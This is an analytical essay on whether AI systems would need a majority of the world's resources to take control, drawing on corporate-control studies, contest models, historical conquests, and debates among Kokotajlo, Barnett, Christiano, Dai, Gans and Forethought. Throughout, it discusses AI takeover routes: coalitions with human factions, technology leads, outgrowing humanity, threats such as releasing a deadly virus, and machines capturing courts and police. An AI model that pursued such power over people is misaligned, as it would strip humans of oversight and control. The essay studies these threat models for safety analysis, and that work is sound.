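The linear and threshold rules give the same result for the 40% stake whether the opposition is scattered or united. The relative rule's result depends on how concentrated the other holdings are, but it still gives the 40% shareholder some control even when another shareholder can run the company alone. It also uses only the size of each holding, so it doesn't account for small holders agreeing to vote together.

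Control can also pass through a chain of companies. If an investor owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a third, the investor controls all three under the threshold rule but has an economic interest of only about 13% in the third. To measure each shareholder's total control, Vitali and colleagues added up the revenue of the companies that the shareholder could control, directly or through such chains.

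When companies own parts of one another, the sum can count the same control repeatedly as it passes around the loop of ownership. With the standard equations, an outsider with a tiny stake in one member of a closely linked group could appear to control the value of the entire group. Vitali and colleagues developed an algorithm to correct this error, which would otherwise have partly determined their results.

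They found that 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of those in the comparison, together held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. Revenue was less concentrated, with 4.35% of the economic actors accounting for 80% of it. The largest holders had about ten times as much control as would be expected from their wealth. Walmart was among the largest corporations by revenue but had no control over the others because it owned no shares in them.

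A densely connected core of 147 corporations held nearly 40% of the control. Three quarters of these corporations were financial firms, and members of the core owned about three quarters of one another's shares.

Vitali and colleagues used the threshold rule for their main results and report that the other two rules led to the same overall findings. This suggests that the concentration of control they found across the network doesn't depend much on the rule. The choice of rule still matters for an individual company, where the same 40% stake can receive anything from no control to almost all of it. Someone modelling a takeover of one company that makes advanced chips, for example, couldn't rely on the network-wide results.

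The study estimates how much control shareholders could exert, whether or not they use it. Financial firms may hold shares as investments, without intending to influence the companies. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge this argument but cite evidence that some financial firms do exert control, and conclude that the top holders are at least in a position to do so by voting or negotiating informally. They also note that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. The 40% figure therefore adds up control that many separate firms could use against one another.

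AI systems that voted the shares held by several large investment firms could change that without buying anything. If every firm used the same model to decide how to vote, rival firms might start to vote as a bloc. The ownership records would stay the same, so none of the three rules would detect the change. An investigator would have to compare the firms' votes before and after they adopted the model, and find out whether their managers could still overrule it.

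## Whether control requires most of the world's resources

A shareholder with 40% of a company can control it if the other shares are spread among many owners. It is less clear whether AI systems could take control of the world with a minority of its wealth, computing power and weapons, or whether even a majority would be enough.

### Making up for a smaller share

A minority can win a conflict if it uses its resources better than the majority does. A contest function expresses this by turning two sides' resources into a chance of winning. Suppose machines hold a share *s* of all resources and people hold the rest, and a unit of resources is *e* times as effective in the machines' hands. The machines' chance of winning is

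(*es*)^*m* / [(*es*)^*m* + (1 − *s*)^*m*]

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly an advantage affects the result. A side with twice the effective resources wins two times out of three if *m* is 1 and four times out of five if *m* is 2.

The odds are even when *es* equals 1 − *s*, so the required share is 1/(1 + *e*) for any value of *m*. The table gives the shares machines would need in some hypothetical cases.

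| Effectiveness per unit (*e*) | Even odds | 90% chance, *m* = 1 | 90% chance, *m* = 2 | 90% chance, *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| 4 | 20% | 69% | 43% | 28% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 15% |

Machines that are four times as effective as people can therefore have a 90% chance of winning with 43% of the resources. If they are only half as effective as people, they need two thirds of the resources for even odds.

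It is hard to know *e* before the conflict, and inferring it from the result is circular because the winner is then more effective by definition. *e* also depends on what the other side has. In an April 2024 comment on Leong's forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that inventing a gun doesn't make someone very powerful if other people can have guns too. By the same reasoning, a very clever AI has no overwhelming advantage in a world full of very clever AIs. If people can use AI systems that remain under their control, *e* moves towards 1 and the share that the machines need moves back towards 50%.

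### The conquistadors and their allies

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a tiny force can take over a far larger society. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, could field. He credits the conquerors' success to technology that was better but not overwhelmingly so, and to skill in strategy and diplomacy gained from earlier conquests.

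A side outnumbered a thousand to one has even odds only if each of its soldiers is worth a thousand of the enemy's. Spanish horses and steel were a great advantage, but hardly that great. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, from a history textbook, also mentions divisions within the two empires. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an ambush while some 40,000 of the emperor's soldiers were stationed nearby, and the size of that army mattered little once its commander was a prisoner. Pizarro then formed alliances with local peoples on the way to the capital.

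Allies greatly reduce how effective invaders need to be. Suppose 500 invaders face 500,000 local soldiers, and 200,000 of these change sides. The invaders' coalition is now outnumbered only three to two, so it has even odds if it is 1.5 times as effective as its opponents.

Kokotajlo accepts that the Spanish had such help but thinks an AI would have it too. In a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, he suggests that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one faction and somehow ends up in charge.

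Disease also helped the conquerors. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and contributed as much to the city's fall as military resources and strategy did. Barnett made a similar objection to Kokotajlo, who replied that disease can't have cut the empires' strength by more than about 90%, so a small force could still take over a region 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society which loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo's best counterexample is Afonso, who had no help from disease, although Barnett notes that he mostly took ports rather than whole civilisations. After reading several histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo stood by his original conclusion.

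Whether these cases show that a minority can win depends on whether the conqueror's side includes allies. A modeller should include them when predicting the outcome of the war, since they fight. When judging who has control afterwards, the modeller should include them only if the conqueror can command them against their wishes. Cortés met that condition when he imposed Spanish authority on the native groups that had helped him. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a conqueror doesn't need to own most of the resources, but weaker evidence that a coalition can win with a small minority of them.

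### Beating rivals one at a time

The contest function assumes that everyone else unites against the machines. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, instead models a "jungle" economy, where the strong can rob the weak and nobody can form a coalition, so an AI only has to be stronger than each person individually.

The contest function can show how much this assumption matters. Suppose ten equally effective parties each hold 10% of all resources, and *m* is 2. A party that fights the other nine together has a 1.2% chance of winning. If it fights them one at a time and takes each loser's resources, its chance is 50% in the first fight, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Its chance of beating all nine is about 30%. This assumes that the others wait to be attacked, without uniting or conquering each other, though they would have good reason not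 to wait.

Gans's AI starts with no resources and no strength. It uses resources to become stronger, uses that strength to take more from weaker people, and repeats the process. It is guaranteed to become the strongest agent if overtaking the next person always yields more resources than it uses up. The AI must also already have the resources each step requires, so the first step must require none.

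For example, suppose ten people each own 10 units. The AI uses no units to overtake the weakest and 6 to overtake each of the others. It has 10 units after the first step, 14 after the second and 18 after the third, and it eventually overtakes everyone. But if overtaking the fourth person required 20 units, the AI would be stuck at 18, even if every later step required very few. In this model, then, one well-defended rival could stop an AI that would otherwise win.

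Gans also argues that an AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, an AI that wants to make paperclips would have to create one that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its creator and would spend all available resources on gaining more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem that people face with AI, so it doesn't create the specialist. It can still create research AIs, because they have no power to seize its resources, and it gets whatever else it needs by voluntary trade.

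One objection is that the paperclip AI could tell the specialist to hand over its gains and then switch itself off. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished, so it would keep accumulating power just in case. He concedes that his argument fails if an AI can improve its own abilities while committing itself to its original goals, and leaves open whether it can. The argument also works only if the AI foresees the danger. A less careful AI might create the specialist anyway, just as people might build an AI they can't control.

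### A lead in technology

Another way to win with a minority of resources is to have better technology than everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a project could gain such a lead even if AI progress is continuous and spread among many projects, without the sudden jump in capabilities that people often assume is necessary. He puts the chance that one project or AI could take over the world at 30% or more, supposing that the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

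Kokotajlo compares countries using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time, which corresponds to having about 3.2 times the opponent's effective resources in the contest function with *m* equal to 2. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

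A project could build such a lead without producing more innovations than everyone else combined. Suppose one project makes 12 discoveries a year, nine others make 10 each, and all keep their discoveries secret. The leader makes less than 12% of the discoveries, but after five years it has 60, and each rival needs another year to reach that number. The lead keeps growing as long as the discoveries stay secret. Kokotajlo thinks leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research would. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its own bomb.

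One objection is that the other nine projects could pool their work. Kokotajlo thinks sharing research is harder than organising a trade embargo, and that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. The second point would support his conclusion that one project could gain such an advantage, but not the idea that a minority can win, since the coalition might include most of the world.

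Kokotajlo's comparison across time also leaves out the step of turning designs into weapons. The Germany of 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910 because it had already built its tanks and aircraft, not just designed them. An AI project with a six-month lead in software might have no better weapons than its rivals, and factories may not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo describes his case as an argument by analogy and is not very confident in it.

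Commenters on Grace's post also discussed this problem in terms of budgets. One claim was that a team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader called this too strict, because controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough, and because a project could steal resources instead of producing them. Paul Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

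Christiano considered an abrupt change in the value of different resources more plausible. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% without acquiring anything new. He thought this unlikely, but it would complicate any threshold based on shares of resources. If the company then took over, a modeller would count it as a tiny minority at the old prices but a majority at the new ones.

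### Why influence might follow resources

The best-known argument that a small group of machines would stay small is the strategy-stealing assumption, which EleutherAI used to defend one of its model's inputs. Christiano (2019) applies it to influence over the long-run future, assuming that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain such influence, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much.

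In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If the people are divided into 99 equal groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI does. People together should therefore expect to keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. The argument doesn't rule out a takeover. One of the hundred parties might still end up with everything, but there is only a 1% chance that it would be the AI.

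In the contest function, the argument corresponds to setting *e* to 1. If *m* is also 1, the AI's chance of winning equals its share, even when everyone else is united. If *m* is 2, an AI with a 1% share has a 0.01% chance against united opposition. So if the assumption holds, an AI with a small share is unlikely to take over, and very unlikely to do so if people cooperate.

The main objections concern whether people could copy what the AI does. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that people may be unable to copy a complicated strategy because they can't understand it. They could ask their own AI to carry it out, but an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, which an unaligned AI could exploit. Dai also pointed out that unaligned AIs may care more about the distant future than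 people do and so invest more. Christiano had treated this as a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that even that could deprive people of much of the value of the future.

Christiano added another possible failure, in which some people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. An AI that could survive without people could also threaten to release a deadly virus, a threat people couldn't credibly make in return.

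Small failures of the strategy-stealing assumption can have large effects if they persist. If the AI's resources grew by ten percentage points a year more than everyone else's, its share would rise from 1% to 50% in about 46 years. Christiano presents strategy-stealing as an assumption made for the sake of argument, not as a prediction. It is a reason to expect influence to follow resources if people have equally capable AI that does what they want, but nobody has shown that they will have such AI.

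### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A majority of the world's resources might lead to control through growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. It covers countries and sets aside military intervention, but the reasoning also applies to a machine population with its own economy.

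When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could make growth accelerate, because an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. In its simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at *Y*₀ and *k* is a constant, output at time *t* is

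*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The larger economy now grows faster, so its share rises. The table shows an invented case in which the leader starts with 60% of world output, initially grows 10% a year, and doesn't trade with the other side.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
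| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 10, which is impossible, so the result depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. If all economies grew at the same steady rate after year 5, the leader's share would stay at 67%. The leader reaches 98% only after its economy has grown a hundredfold.

The 50% line matters in this model because of trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc, so a country with 25% of world output, roughly the US share today, would fall behind if the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves. A country with more than half could refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else. That makes 50% a dynamic threshold, unlike in Sytsma's model of two economies, where the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows. Forethought thinks the United States could pass 50%. Britain's share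 of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Others can copy the technologies a leader has to discover, as China and Japan did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Even the announcement of OpenAI's o1 model, with a graph of its performance, made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can also learn by buying access to an AI system and studying its outputs, or by taking apart a chip or a robot.

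The leader would also have strong reasons to share its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would do so.

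A country with a majority of world output might also make that majority permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would keep its lead even after others had copied all its technology. Forethought doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

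A single company would face a harder task. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work is closer to one doubling a year. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, and its monopoly would probably be over by then.

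Even a country with 99% of world output might not control the others. A country with less than 1% can have nuclear weapons today, and the leading country would need a reliable defence against them before it could dictate terms. Forethought's analysis leaves out military matters, so it shows how a majority share of output could grow into near-total economic dominance, but it does not show that this dominance would settle conflicts.

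### Nearly everything, but not control

In a comment on Leong's post, Barnett objects more directly to treating a large machine share as a takeover. The post linked to Leonard Dung's philosophical paper *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of world income but live well, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep people poor and oppressed. He considers the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome. Dung replied that he had meant something closer to the second, but that both would be significant.

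The arithmetic supports Barnett on living standards. If world income grew a thousandfold and people received 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as they have now. But a high income doesn't show who has control. People could receive the same 1% whether they were able to stop the machines from taking it or depended entirely on the machines' goodwill.

Barnett also argued that one can easily pick out groups of people who own more than 99% of the world's wealth and have never tried to take over. Everyone outside Iceland is one such group. Together they could easily conquer Iceland, but they have no common plan and mostly don't want to. AIs that held 99% of wealth might be just as divided, in which case one could infer little from their combined share about what any of them could do.

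A group that unites may not stay united. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. After that, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may decide not to form a bloc at all. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology, binding commitments or a strong government could hold a bloc together. AI systems might make binding commitments more easily than people do if they can inspect each other's code, but this is speculative.

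A majority holder may also depend on others. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds. The leader would then need about 19 months to recover if output normally doubled every year, but only 11 days if it doubled every week. Fast growth therefore makes this dependence less of a constraint, provided the leader can replace the missing suppliers equally fast. Until it replaces them, people who controlled one essential factory could withhold its output from AIs that owned everything else.

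Law might protect a minority for longer. In a January 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett compared people to the European aristocracy, whose influence declined with industrialisation although individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off. He also observed that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet we rarely fear that others will kill or rob us, because the law protects us. People could live off their property the way retired people live off their savings.

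*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. It concedes that only a small fraction of people would own capital, and that the arrangement depends on AI systems not sabotaging it.

The weakness of this argument is that somebody has to enforce the law. If human police and courts can still make a machine-run company obey a judgment, the machines don't have control, however much they own. If machines run the police and the courts, people's rights last only as long as the machines uphold them. Machines might uphold them because they need property law to protect them from each other. But legal systems have often protected citizens' property while denying that protection to enslaved or colonised people, so machines could exclude humans in the same way.

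Barnett also argues that machines would usually prefer trade to war, because war is wasteful. Dai answered that economists still disagree about why wars happen, and that misjudgement alone could cause one. If AIs are 99% sure of winning and people think their own chance is 50%, their expected shares add up to 149% of what is at stake. No peaceful division could satisfy both sides unless they expected their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 49% of it.

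### The case for 50%

Holding most of the world's resources is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in general. AI systems need a majority for even odds of taking control if their opponents are united, use resources at least as well as the AI systems do, and lose no allies to them. A majority is sufficient only if the AI systems act together, can do without the people they want to overrule, are not bound by any law that people can enforce, and can turn what they own into force or some other means of settling disputes.

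These conditions fit a war between two united, self-sufficient powers much better than an economy in which machines and people work for the same firms. Even in such a war, crossing 50% makes very little difference by itself. With equal effectiveness and *m* equal to 2, a side with 51% of the resources has a 52% chance of winning.
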